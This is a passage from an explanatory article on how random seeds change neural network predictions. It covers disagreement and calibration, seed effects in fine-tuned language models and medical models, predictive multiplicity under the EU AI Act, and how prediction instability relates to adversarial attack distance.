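This also means that much of the variation in accuracy comes from the test set being finite. The coin-flip part of the variance shrinks as the test set grows, but any variance from real differences in quality between networks remains. Jordan proves that subtracting the coin-flip part from the measured variance and multiplying the result by $n/(n-1)$ gives an unbiased estimate of the variance on the underlying distribution, from which the test images are sampled. After 64 epochs, the estimated standard deviation on this distribution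 was 0.033 points, which makes the variance about 20 times smaller than on the test set. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the standard deviation was 0.118 points on the test set and an estimated 0.034 points on the distribution.

### Why disagreement is close to the error rate

Summers and Dinneen's error and disagreement rates are close, which fits a pattern that Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) reported in *Distributional Generalization* for pairs of models trained on separate samples of the same size. Two models that each have a 10% error rate could disagree on anywhere from 0% of inputs, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if they never err on the same input. In practice they disagreed on close to 10%, and the pattern held for neural networks, decision trees and other methods.

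Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that two networks disagree on nearly as many inputs as each gets wrong, even when they share training data and differ only in seed. Across 100 networks that were trained on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and differed only in their initial weights, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement 30.7%. With separate training data, the figures were 34.1% and 35.4%. Sharing data therefore lowered disagreement only slightly, although one would expect it to produce shared mistakes and much less disagreement.

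Nakkiran and Bansal found that the equality between error and disagreement fails for individual inputs. Many inputs have more disagreement than error, many others have more error than disagreement, and the two groups roughly balance. The equality therefore can't be explained by every run getting easy inputs right and guessing at random on hard ones. If that were the case, error and disagreement would both be zero on each easy input and, with ten classes, both be 90% on each hard one.

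Jiang and colleagues explain the balance by calibration. Treat each run as casting one vote, and let $q_c(x)$ be the share of runs that label input $x$ as class $c$. The vote is calibrated if, for every class $c$ and every share $q$,

$$P\big(y = c \mid q_c(x) = q\big) = q$$

where $y$ is the true label. For example, if we collect all the pictures that 70% of runs label as cats, then 70% of them should really be cats.

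Suppose that 70% of runs label each of 100 pictures a cat and the other 30% label it a dog. If the vote is calibrated, 70 of the pictures are cats and 30 are dogs. A single run mislabels each cat with probability 0.3 and each dog with probability 0.7, so it makes 70 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.7 = 42 errors on average. Two runs disagree on each picture with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so they disagree on 42 pictures on average. The average number of errors equals the average number of disagreements, even though the error rate is 30% on each cat and 70% on each dog.

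The general proof has the same form. A run errs on an input of class $c$ with probability $1 - q_c$. Calibration lets us replace the indicator of the true class by the share of votes for it, which gives

$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}\sum_c \mathbf{1}[y=c]\,(1-q_c) = \mathbb{E}\sum_c q_c(1-q_c) = \text{disagreement}$$

The last step holds because one run predicts class $c$ with probability $q_c$ and an independent run predicts a different class with probability $1-q_c$.

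Calibration also lets us predict the variance of accuracy without retraining. With two classes, $\varepsilon_i$ equals either $q$ or $1-q$, depending on the true label, so $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i) = q(1-q)$ in both cases. This is half of $2q(1-q)$, the disagreement on that input, and average disagreement equals average error. The average of $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$ is therefore half the error rate, and the independent-errors formula becomes

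$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) \approx \frac{\text{error}}{2n}$$

With 10% error on 10,000 inputs, the standard deviation of the error rate across training runs is about 0.22 percentage points. The usual binomial variance, $\text{error}(1-\text{error})/n$, gives a standard deviation of 0.30 points, which is too high because the formula treats every input as equally likely to be misclassified. Most inputs are classified correctly in almost every run and some are misclassified in almost every run, and neither kind adds much variance.

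Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, one for each way of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. It explained 99.6% of the variation in the measured standard deviations, and its squared error in predicting the variance was about 70 times smaller than the binomial formula's. For $k$ classes, calibration gives only a lower bound on the variance, $\text{error}/(nk)$. On ten-class CIFAR-10, this bound corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.075 points, half the measured value.

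Nobody has fully explained why the votes should be calibrated. In Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, AlexNet, an early image classifier, labelled 20.9% of the dogs in ImageNet as terriers, close to the true share of 22.4%, but it was often wrong about which dogs were terriers. If each training run gets the proportions right but assigns the doubtful cases differently, the votes could be approximately calibrated. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that none of this work gives conditions under which independently trained models will agree.

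### Where these results fail

The independent-errors formula fails when training is short. After 4 epochs, it predicts a standard deviation of 0.22 points in test-set accuracy, but Jordan measured 0.56. Most of the extra variance comes from real differences in quality between the networks, whose accuracy on the underlying distribution has an estimated standard deviation of 0.52 points. A high learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) has a similar effect. Doubling it from the best setting raised the standard deviation on the test set only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but made the variance on the underlying distribution five times larger.

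Unstable fine-tuning is another exception. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model, 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. Across runs, the smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set but an estimated 0.21 on the distribution, so most of the variation in its test scores was noise. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Some of its seeds did produce better models than others, so it makes sense to train several and keep the best.

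Differences in accuracy between seeds also become real under distribution shift, where the test inputs differ in kind from the training data. Jordan's ImageNet networks had an estimated standard deviation in accuracy of 0.257 points on a collection of sketches, compared with 0.034 on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Seeds that did well on sketches had no detectable advantage on ObjectNet, another shifted collection, so there was no generally robust seed.

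These exceptions break the assumption that errors are independent, but a calibrated vote doesn't require that assumption, so none of them by itself shows that disagreement stops matching error. Jordan's full formula for two classes has a second term for the variance of quality on the distribution, and $\text{error}/(2n)$ is accurate only when this term is small.

Distribution shift can also break calibration. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches of the same seven classes) and tested them on others. For pre-trained networks, the equality held approximately in most combinations. It failed for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and for those trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

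*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes a different failure, caused by noisy labels. Suppose a certain kind of blurred picture is randomly labeled "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. Networks that reproduce these proportions will have 42% error and 42% disagreement, as before. But networks that have learned the best possible rule will predict "cat" every time, so they never disagree but are still wrong 30% of the time. Agreement between runs is no evidence that a label is right when the remaining error comes from the labels themselves.

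Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the calibration argument is circular as a way of estimating error without labels, because checking whether the vote is calibrated requires labels. Jiang and colleagues concede this. The objection matters more because Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration can't be assumed. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured calibration on subsets of the test data with increasing disagreement. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and was worse still on a shifted test set.

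Oddly, the error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the relationship seems more robust than the explanation for it. Disagreement is a useful warning sign for a group of inputs, but checking whether it exactly equals the error requires labelled data.

### Fine-tuned language models

Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, looked for the same hidden disagreement in language models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (about 350 million weights) and Llama 3.2-3B (about 3.2 billion) with ten seeds on each of twelve tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language-understanding tests. Both models are small by 2026 standards.

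Their consistency measure is the share of test inputs to which two runs give the same label, averaged over all 45 pairs of runs. It is simply 100% minus disagreement. Correct-consistency counts only the inputs that both runs label correctly, so subtracting it from consistency gives the share on which two runs agree on a wrong answer. The table converts some of their results into these terms. (They call their measure of spread in accuracy a variance, but their formula takes the square root, so it is a standard deviation.)

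| Task | Model | Error | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (duplicate questions) | RoBERTa | 8.0% | 0.06 | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| QQP | Llama | 10.6% | 0.09 | 3.4% | 8.9% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | RoBERTa | 4.4% | 0.55 | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| SST-2 | Llama | 3.2% | 0.27 | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| WiC (word meanings) | RoBERTa | 31.4% | 2.77 | 19.6% | 21.6% |
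| WiC | Llama | 31.3% | 1.58 | 14.1% | 24.2% |
| COPA (cause and effect) | RoBERTa | 27.0% | 16.83 | 35.1% | 9.4% |
| COPA | Llama | 15.8% | 5.17 | 13.2% | 9.2% |

QQP is the clearest case of accuracy staying steady while individual predictions change. RoBERTa's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.06 points across seeds, but two runs gave different answers to about one question pair in 23.

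Disagreement can also be a poor estimate of error for fine-tuned models. Llama's disagreement was lower than its error on all eleven tasks that Bui and colleagues scored by accuracy, and less than a third of its error on QQP. The runs shared many of their mistakes. One likely reason is that they all started from the same pre-trained weights, though noisy labels would have the same effect. Pre-training can't be the full explanation, since Jiang and colleagues found that, under distribution shift, disagreement was often closer to error for pre-trained image networks than for randomly initialised ones.

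RoBERTa's disagreement exceeded its error on COPA and on two other tasks where its accuracy varied by more than 13 points. This looks like the instability that Jordan found in the larger BERT. The training settings may be partly responsible, because the standard deviation on RTE, which is in both collections, was 1.48 points in the GLUE experiments and 16.67 in the SuperGLUE ones.

Llama's accuracy varied less than RoBERTa's on ten of the twelve tasks, but its consistency was higher on only eight. Bui and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning method helped keep its accuracy stable. For Llama they used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights (here about 2.3 million) and leaves the original weights unchanged. But they changed the model and the method together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Consistency tended to be higher on tasks with larger training sets, but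 the correlation was only 0.43 across eleven tasks, too weak to rule out chance.

### Is the variation harmless?

Jordan calls the variation "harmless" on the main training distribution, since every fully trained network performs almost equally well on it. This conclusion is reasonable for someone who cares only about average accuracy on familiar data. It means that one training run is enough to judge a long, stable training procedure, and that searching for a good seed wastes computing time. Jordan adds that the conclusion doesn't extend to shifted data, where networks with matching test scores can differ noticeably in quality.

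Bui and colleagues are concerned with individual predictions because a change in one can have severe consequences in areas such as medical diagnosis and autonomous driving. If a hospital retrains a diagnostic model with a different random seed and its accuracy stays at 94%, the number of misdiagnosed patients stays about the same, but some patients whom the old model would have diagnosed correctly now get a wrong diagnosis.

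Before the seed is drawn, I think nobody is worse off with one run than with another. If the vote on a patient is split 70 to 30, the case is probably a hard one, and any single run is as good a guess as any other. But using many runs can be better than using one. In the earlier group of 100 pictures with a calibrated 70–30 vote, a single run makes 42 errors on average, while always taking the majority label makes 30. The 12 extra errors come from letting one seed decide. Comparing single runs doesn't reveal them, because every run makes about the same number of them.

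## Which inputs get different predictions in different runs?

Networks that differ only in their seed agree on most inputs and disagree repeatedly on the rest. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of medical image dataset and network architecture in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. The 50 networks in each group differed only in the random initial weights of their last layer. With one architecture, 1.2% of blood-cell images got more than one label across the 50 networks, and with another, 50% of breast ultrasound images did.

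*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports a similar split for a fine-tuned model. Across twelve runs, 92.0% of test items came out right every time, 1.8% never did, and 6.2% depended on the run. (The runs also used four different amounts of training data, so the seed may not account for all of that 6.2%.)

The unstable inputs tend to be close calls between two classes, inputs unlike most of the training data, or members of small subgroups.

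### Close calls and unfamiliar inputs

For logistic regression, which applies the logistic function to a weighted sum of an input's features, there is a formula for which predictions are unstable. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, kept the training inputs fixed and redrew their labels at random, as if the same borrowers had taken out the same loans again and some had had different luck. They then refitted the model. This isn't run-to-run variance, because the labels change and the seed plays no part, but it shows what makes a prediction easy to move. If the original model gives an input $x$ the probability $p$, the variance of the refitted probability is approximately

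$$p^2(1-p)^2 \; x^{\top} H^{-1} x, \qquad H = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\, x_j x_j^{\top}$$

where the sum runs over the training examples. The factor $x^{\top} H^{-1} x$ is the variance of the logit, and it is large when few training examples resemble $x$. The factor $p^2(1-p)^2$ converts this into a variance of the probability, and it is largest at $p = 0.5$. An input can therefore be unstable because it is a close call or because the model has seen little like it.

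Suppose the data consist of two groups that have no features in common, and everyone within a group has the same features. The formula then reduces to $p(1-p)/n$, where $n$ is the size of the group. For an uncertain prediction of $p = 0.5$, the standard deviation is 0.005 in a group of 10,000 and 0.05 in a group of 100. Even a fairly confident prediction of 0.95 has a standard deviation of 0.022 in the smaller group, more than four times that of the uncertain prediction in the larger group.

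In real data, predictions may be almost completely stable for most people and very unstable for a few. George and colleagues applied the same procedure to 13 million American home loans, using decision trees to predict missed payments. For 98% of the loans, the standard deviation of the predicted probability was below one percentage point, but the highest was about 15 points. Predictions were more likely to be unstable for people who had missed a payment.

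Neural networks have no equally simple formula, but the same reasoning should apply to them. Every run has to fit the training examples, so predictions are similar across runs where examples are plentiful and depend more on chance where they are scarce.

A wrong label on a test input doesn't affect the variance of its predictions, because test labels aren't used in training. If a clear picture of a cat in the test set is labelled "dog", every run may confidently predict "cat", and the picture will look like a stable error. A wrong label in the training data can make predictions unstable if some runs memorise it and others don't. The effect should be greatest around atypical inputs, which have few correctly labelled neighbours to outweigh the mistake. This is inferred from how training works, not from measurements.

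### Patients near the threshold

In their study of medical predictions, Miller and Blume tested how instability varies with a patient's risk. They first simulated patients from a known formula, so they knew each patient's true risk. Only three of the five predictors affected the outcome. About half the patients had the outcome, and the threshold for treatment was a predicted risk of about 53%.

The study compared three versions of logistic regression with two neural networks. One version used L-BFGS, a deterministic fitting method, and another used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which processes the data in small random batches. The third also used L-BFGS but added polynomial features, such as squares of the predictors. One network had one hidden layer (281 weights) and the other had two (33,841 weights). Both networks used SGD.

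Each model was trained 100 times, either on newly drawn patients or on the same patients with a new random seed, and tested on a fixed set of 10,000 patients. The models were almost equally accurate. With newly drawn data, their average accuracy ranged from 72.4% to 73.8% when trained on 500 patients and from 74.0% to 74.1% when trained on 5,000. The table gives the average width of the 95% interval, in percentage points, for patients with a true risk of 40–50%.

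| Model | New data, 500 patients | New data, 5,000 patients | New seed only, 500 patients | New seed only, 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L-BFGS | 26.0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 24.0 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 10.5 |
| Logistic regression, polynomial | 40.7 | 13.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 38.9 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.9 |
| Network, two hidden layers | 49.1 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 9.3 |

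With 500 training patients, the larger network's predictions for such a patient typically spanned 49 percentage points, depending on which patients were in the training data. With 5,000 patients, this width fell by a factor of 3.2, as statistical theory predicts for ten times as much data ($\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$). The width due to the seed alone fell much less, from 13.7 to 9.3 points.

Miller and Blume describe the instability from seeds as comparable in size to the instability from new data, which overstates the seed instability for small samples. If we square the widths to compare variances, the larger network's seed variance was only about 8% of its new-data variance with 500 patients and about 36% with 5,000, so the description fits better as the dataset grows.

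They also conclude that flexible models are less stable. With new data, the larger network had the widest intervals for patients with a true risk between 20% and 80%, but polynomial logistic regression sometimes had wider ones at the extremes. When the seed changed, the fitting method also mattered. With 5,000 patients, logistic regression fitted by SGD varied more than either network, although it had only six weights. Regularised logistic regression has a single best set of weights, so this spread must come from SGD stopping at different points around it. L-BFGS reaches the same solution every time, so its spread is zero.

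The next table shows how instability depended on true risk for the larger network, trained on 500 patients with only the seed changing between runs. Two runs disagree if their predictions fall on opposite sides of the treatment threshold. The last column is each width divided by $p(1-p)$ at the middle of the risk band, which is roughly the width in logits.

| True risk | Interval width (points) | Disagreement | Approximate width in logits |
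|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 3.6 | 0.0% | 0.76 |
| 20–30% | 9.9 | 0.4% | 0.53 |
| 40–50% | 13.7 | 6.2% | 0.55 |
| 50–60% | 13.6 | 8.3% | 0.55 |
| 70–80% | 9.3 | 0.7% | 0.50 |
| 90–100% | 2.2 | 0.0% | 0.46 |

Across runs, predicted risk varied most for patients in the middle of the risk range, but the logit varied by a similar amount across almost the whole range. Most of the peak in the middle therefore comes from the shape of the logistic function, not from greater uncertainty in these patients' scores. Disagreement between runs peaks much more sharply because a decision changes only when the prediction crosses the threshold.

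The two kinds of instability affected different patients in data from GUSTO-I, a clinical trial of heart-attack patients, about 7% of whom died within 30 days. Miller and Blume set the treatment threshold near a 7% predicted risk. High-risk patients had the widest intervals, while the treatment decision was least stable for patients near the threshold. The network had wider intervals than logistic regression in every condition. The logistic regression used L-BFGS, so it could not vary with the seed.

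High-risk patients were rare in the trial, so the models had few examples to learn from. The slope $p(1-p)$ also increases as the risk rises towards 50%. Both effects would widen the intervals of high-risk patients, but these patients were so far above the threshold that the variation rarely changed their treatment. For a patient near 7%, a shift of one or two percentage points could change it. This is a single dataset, so the peak may be elsewhere for other diseases, but it shows that the patients with the least certain risk estimates need not have the least certain treatment.

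### Rare classes and subgroups

The earliest of these subgroup studies compared the stability of accuracy scores, not of individual predictions. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained each network ten times and measured how much its accuracy on different parts of the test set varied between runs. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy on the most variable class was 4 times that of overall accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the ratio was 23.

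Zhuang and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with yes-or-no attributes. The standard deviation of accuracy on older people was up to 3.3 times that on the whole collection. For the false-negative rate, the share of people with the attribute whom the network misses, the standard deviation for men was up to 4.6 times that on the whole collection. Men with the attribute made up 0.8% of the data. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that randomness in training disproportionately affects under-represented groups.

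Some of this would happen even if every picture were equally unstable. When errors behave like independent coin flips, the standard deviation of a group's accuracy is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pictures in the group, so smaller groups have noisier scores. A CIFAR-10 class contains a tenth of the test pictures, which gives a ratio of class to overall standard deviation of about 3.2. A CIFAR-100 class contains a hundredth, which gives 10. The published ratios are the largest among the classes, so we should expect them to exceed these figures.

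The same calculation explains nearly all the result for men. They were 5.7% of the people with the attribute, which gives an expected ratio of 4.2, close to the observed 4.6. Older people were 22% of the collection, which gives 2.1, so the observed 3.3 suggests that their individual predictions were also less stable. With only ten runs, though, a ratio like this could easily be off by a third.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, provide more direct evidence by counting the individuals whose predictions changed. They trained small networks on US census data to predict whether a person had a high income. High-earning women, the smallest group in the data, were almost twice as likely as members of any other group to have their predicted label change at least once after accuracy had settled.

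These changes happened between epochs of a single run, not between runs. Ganesh and colleagues argue that epochs can stand in for runs, because a measure of unfairness between men and women varied about as much across the epochs of one run as across 200 separate runs. That supports using epochs to estimate how much a group score varies, but it doesn't show that predictions for the same individuals are unstable in both cases.

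Their results also qualify the earlier finding that the source of randomness matters little. Across 50 runs that shared their data order but not their initial weights, the unfairness measure rose and fell almost in step (a correlation of 0.94), compared with a correlation of 0.04 when runs shared their initial weights but not their data order. This seems to be because the last few batches push a whole group's predictions in one direction. Ganesh and colleagues could shift accuracy between groups by reordering the data for a single final epoch, with little effect on overall accuracy. Studies of minority groups should therefore vary the data order, even if changing the initial weights produces as much disagreement overall.

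### Ambiguous is not the same as unstable

If every run gives a blurred photograph a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a dog, the prediction is very uncertain but has no run-to-run variance. The uncertainty comes from the photograph, and training more networks will not reduce it.

Small differences between runs may flip the label of a photograph whose top two classes have almost equal probabilities. A high flip rate can therefore come from near-ties as well as from runs that assign substantially different probabilities. The variance of the predicted probability across runs distinguishes these cases.

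Runs can also agree on a label that the evidence doesn't support. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) generated points on a plane, with one region where positive and negative labels were equally likely. They trained 10,000 decision trees, varying the seed and settings such as depth. When all the trees used the same 8,000 training points, they made similar predictions even in that region. When each tree had a fresh sample of 8,000 points, their predictions there split about evenly, matching the label probabilities.

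The trees in the first experiment agreed because they had all learned the same chance patterns in one sample. Neural network training is more random than decision tree training, so networks may not agree as much. But low variance across seeds doesn't show that an input is unambiguous, because a different training set might have led to a different prediction. One way to check is to retrain on bootstrap samples, which are drawn at random with replacement from the original data. In this test, the predictions of 200 trees trained this way came close to the correct split.

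### Do large networks stumble on the same inputs as small ones?

If instability is a property of the input, a researcher could find unstable inputs with small networks, which take less compute, and expect large ones to do poorly on them too. Albiero, Mehta and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea on ImageNet in *Confusing Large Models by Confusing Small Models*. They trained a 50-layer ResNet with three seeds and averaged the three predictions for each picture after each epoch. The picture's confusion score is the mean entropy of these averaged predictions over 100 epochs.

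Most pictures had low scores. The planes and space shuttles with the highest scores tended to appear from unusual angles, in tight crops or against unexpected backgrounds. The scores from the 50-layer network correlated strongly with those from a 152-layer one, and somewhat less strongly with those from a network with a different design. Eighteen publicly available networks, some much larger, also made more errors on the pictures that were difficult for the small network.

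This is good evidence that the same pictures are difficult for small and large networks, but weaker evidence about run-to-run variance, since the entropy of an average prediction also includes uncertainty that all the runs share. When Albiero and colleagues computed the score from a single seed, which can't capture disagreement between runs, it predicted errors nearly as well.

Lockfisch and colleagues later compared network sizes more directly by training 50 copies each of a smaller and a larger version of EfficientNet, with 5.3 million and 19.5 million weights. An image counts as stable here if all 50 copies of a network gave it the same label. On chest X-rays, 5.2% of the images were stable at one size and unstable at the other, although average accuracy barely changed. On breast ultrasound, 30.8% of the images switched, with about 22% becoming stable in the larger network and 9% becoming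 unstable, while accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%. Instability therefore depends on both the input and the network, so a small network can only roughly predict which inputs will be unstable in a large one.

When the amount of training data changes, the set of inputs that models get wrong may change less than the set of inputs whose predictions vary between runs. In the HALDETECT experiments, two runs shared about 60% of their combined errors when trained on the same amount of data, and about 57% when trained on different amounts.

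### Predictive multiplicity and the EU AI Act

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals. It is broader than run-to-run variance, because the models may differ in their settings or training data as well as their seeds. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose using it to meet the requirements of the EU AI Act.

The Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, including some that screen job applicants. It also requires the provider's technical documentation to cover "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that average accuracy alone can't satisfy this. If half of the equally good models would accept an applicant and the other half would reject her, they say, the models can't make a meaningful decision about her, however accurate they are overall.

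Their measure is the conflict ratio, the share of models that give an input the less common of two labels. For models that differ only in their seed, this is the flip rate. They suggest that the provider train a modest number of alternative models on bootstrap samples, with varied settings and seeds, and keep those whose accuracy is close to the best. The organisation using the system could then compute the conflict ratio for each new person and send contested cases to a human.

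A modest number of models seems to be enough to find most of the inputs that get different predictions, at least for decision trees. On data from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, 500 trees gave conflicting predictions for 48% of the people. An exhaustive search found more than two million equally good trees, but this raised the figure only to 52%.

The legal argument is less certain. The Act doesn't define accuracy or give criteria for choosing the "specific persons", and the duty to tell a system's users how it performs for them applies only "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that checking every affected person goes beyond what the Act currently requires of organisations using these systems. When they wrote, most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment has since moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The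 National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

High variance shows that a label depends on an arbitrary choice, such as the seed, which is a good reason not to rely on a single model for an important decision. It doesn't show that the label is wrong. If the vote is calibrated, a label that 70% of runs give is right 70% of the time. Over a third of Jordan's runs correctly labelled a picture that the rest got wrong.

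Low variance also doesn't show that a label is right. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 networks misclassified. In the HALDETECT experiments, the model submitted to the competition made 35 errors, 18 of them on items that all twelve later runs also got wrong. A person who reviewed only the items on which runs disagreed would miss all of these shared errors.

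## Why might an unstable input be easy to attack?

A change of seed and an attack both flip a label by pushing the logit margin below zero. If an input's margin is small, a small push from either is enough, so we should expect some overlap between unstable and fragile inputs. It is less clear whether, among inputs with equal margins, those whose predictions vary more between runs are also easier to attack.

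### Margin, spread and slope

Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of an input's logit margin over training runs. Let g be the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the input, which is how fast the margin changes as the input moves in the steepest direction. For simplicity, assume g is the same in every run.

If the margin is roughly normally distributed over runs, the chance that a run gets the input wrong is

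$$P(\text{error}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An attack of length $r$ lowers the margin by about $rg$ at most, so the attack distance in a typical run is

$$d \approx \frac{\mu}{g}$$

The second formula treats the margin as linear in the input, so it is exact for a linear classifier, such as the earlier two-pixel one, but only a first-order approximation for a deep network. The whole argument is an illustration built from standard approximations, not a published theorem.

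| μ | σ | g | Chance of error | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 2.3% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 15.9% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 40 | 2.3% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 15.9% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 15.9% | 0.1 |

Halving μ makes the input both less stable and easier to attack. Raising g to 40 makes it four times easier to attack but doesn't make runs err more often. Raising σ to 2 makes errors seven times as common but leaves the typical attack distance at 0.2. In the last row, σ and g are both doubled, and the input is again less stable and easier to attack.

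The two formulas combine into

$$d \approx \frac{\sigma}{g} \cdot \frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

The chance of error depends only on μ/σ. If σ/g were the same for every input, ranking inputs by their chance of error would also rank them by attack distance, but the two rankings can be very different if σ/g varies a lot. Among inputs with the same μ, instability predicts fragility only if σ and g tend to increase together.

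One trained network already gives a rough estimate of the margin, so training many networks to find fragile inputs is worth the compute only if σ provides extra information about g. A researcher who uses the variance of the probability instead of σ also has to account for how that variance shrinks at high confidence, which can make it correlate with fragility through μ alone.

The attack distance also varies between runs, since each network has its own margin. With μ = 2 and g = 10, raising σ from 1 to 2 increases the share of correct runs with a distance below 0.05 from 4.5% to 8.1%. But it also increases the average distance among correct runs from 0.21 to 0.26, because some runs have much larger margins. Higher variance therefore makes it harder to predict how difficult a randomly chosen network will be to attack, rather than simply making the attack easier.

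### How much does the margin explain?

An early case for the importance of the margin came from Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, who argued that adversarial examples exist mainly because many inputs have two nearly equal top logits. Let $\Delta_{1j}$ be the gap between a network's highest logit and that of class $j$, and let $\Gamma_j$ be the rate at which an attack raises logit $j$. To first order, class $j$ overtakes the leader when the perturbation reaches

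$$\hat\epsilon_j = \frac{\Delta_{1j}}{\Gamma_j - \Gamma_1}$$

The attack succeeds at the smallest of these values over all classes. This is the formula μ/g for a single network and a particular attack, where the gap replaces μ and the speed at which the attack closes the gap replaces g.

On MNIST test images, the formula closely predicted the size of attack needed when that size was small. Cubuk and colleagues then replaced each image's closing speed with the dataset average, so that the prediction depended only on the gap between the top two logits. This prediction still correlated strongly with the actual size needed. On this dataset, at least, the gap alone was enough to make a good guess at which images were fragile.

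The gap also explains how accuracy loss grows with the size of the perturbation. For small perturbations, the accuracy lost to a standard attack grew roughly in proportion to ε, with exponents between 0.9 and 1.3, in linear models, ImageNet classifiers and even a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. We should expect this if the gaps are spread fairly evenly near zero, because doubling the perturbation then lets the attack change twice as many predictions. The derivation assumes that the logits are independent, which is doubtful, but the gaps measured in real networks had the predicted distribution.

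Some inputs were almost exactly on the boundary. Changing each colour value by at most 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 255, lowered the accuracy of every ImageNet model that Cubuk and colleagues studied by 10 to 25 percentage points. Changing the seed should also easily change the predicted labels of inputs this close to the boundary, though they did not test that.

They tried to make networks more robust by widening the gaps with a penalty on the entropy of the predictions, which rewards confidence. The gaps grew, and the networks better resisted attacks that used their own gradients, but they did not become significantly harder to fool with black-box attacks, which don't use those gradients.

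In the margin argument, multiplying all of a network's logits by 3 triples μ, σ and g, so the chance of error and the attack distance stay the same. A penalty that mostly inflates the logits would therefore make the network look more confident without moving its decision boundaries. It could still hinder an attack that follows the gradient of the loss, because that gradient is almost zero when a correct prediction is very confident.

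### How much does the slope explain?

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) show that, to first order, an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the slope of the loss, measured as the dual norm of its gradient. For an $L_2$ attack, the dual norm is the gradient's ordinary length. For an $L_\infty$ attack, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and for an $L_1$ attack, it is the largest of those values. The same rule, applied to the margin, gives the distances found earlier for the two-pixel classifier with weights 3 and −4: 0.5/5 = 0.1 for $L_2$, 0.5/7 ≈ 0.071 for $L_\infty$ and 0.5/4 = 0.125 for $L_1$.

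Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many small networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, using several methods to limit the gradients to different degrees. They attacked the networks with changes of at most 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's loss gradient almost completely determined its vulnerability, regardless of the training method.

This is strong evidence that steeper networks are easier to attack, but it compares whole networks, and this question is about inputs to the same network. The loss gradient also depends on the margin as well as on g. With two classes, its length is $(1-p)\,g$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. If g is 10, a margin of 2 gives a loss gradient of about 1.2, and a margin of 6 gives about 0.025. A large loss gradient can therefore mean a steep margin, a small margin or both.

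As their networks trained for longer, test accuracy kept improving, but the networks also became easier to attack. The gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. Jordan's networks disagreed less with one another after longer training. The two studies used different networks and training schedules, but together they suggest that longer training could make predictions both more repeatable and easier to attack.

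The gradient at a single point also gives only limited information about attack distance. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that two classifiers can give the same label to every input and still have completely different gradients, except close to the decision boundary. Attack distance depends only on where the labels change, so two such classifiers have the same attack distance at every input.

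For example, suppose the boundary is 1 unit away from an input, and the margin zigzags between 4 and 6 with a slope of 50 until just before the boundary. The formula μ/g gives a distance of about 0.1, a tenth of the true value. The formula can also overestimate the distance if the margin is flat at the input and drops sharply nearby. The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggest that the first-order formula works reasonably well for small attacks on ordinary networks, but it isn't guaranteed to be accurate for a particular input.

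### Do spread and slope rise together?

A linear classifier has the same gradient at every input, so g is constant and the margin alone determines the order of attack distances. The spread between runs can still differ from input to input, but it gives no further information about that order.

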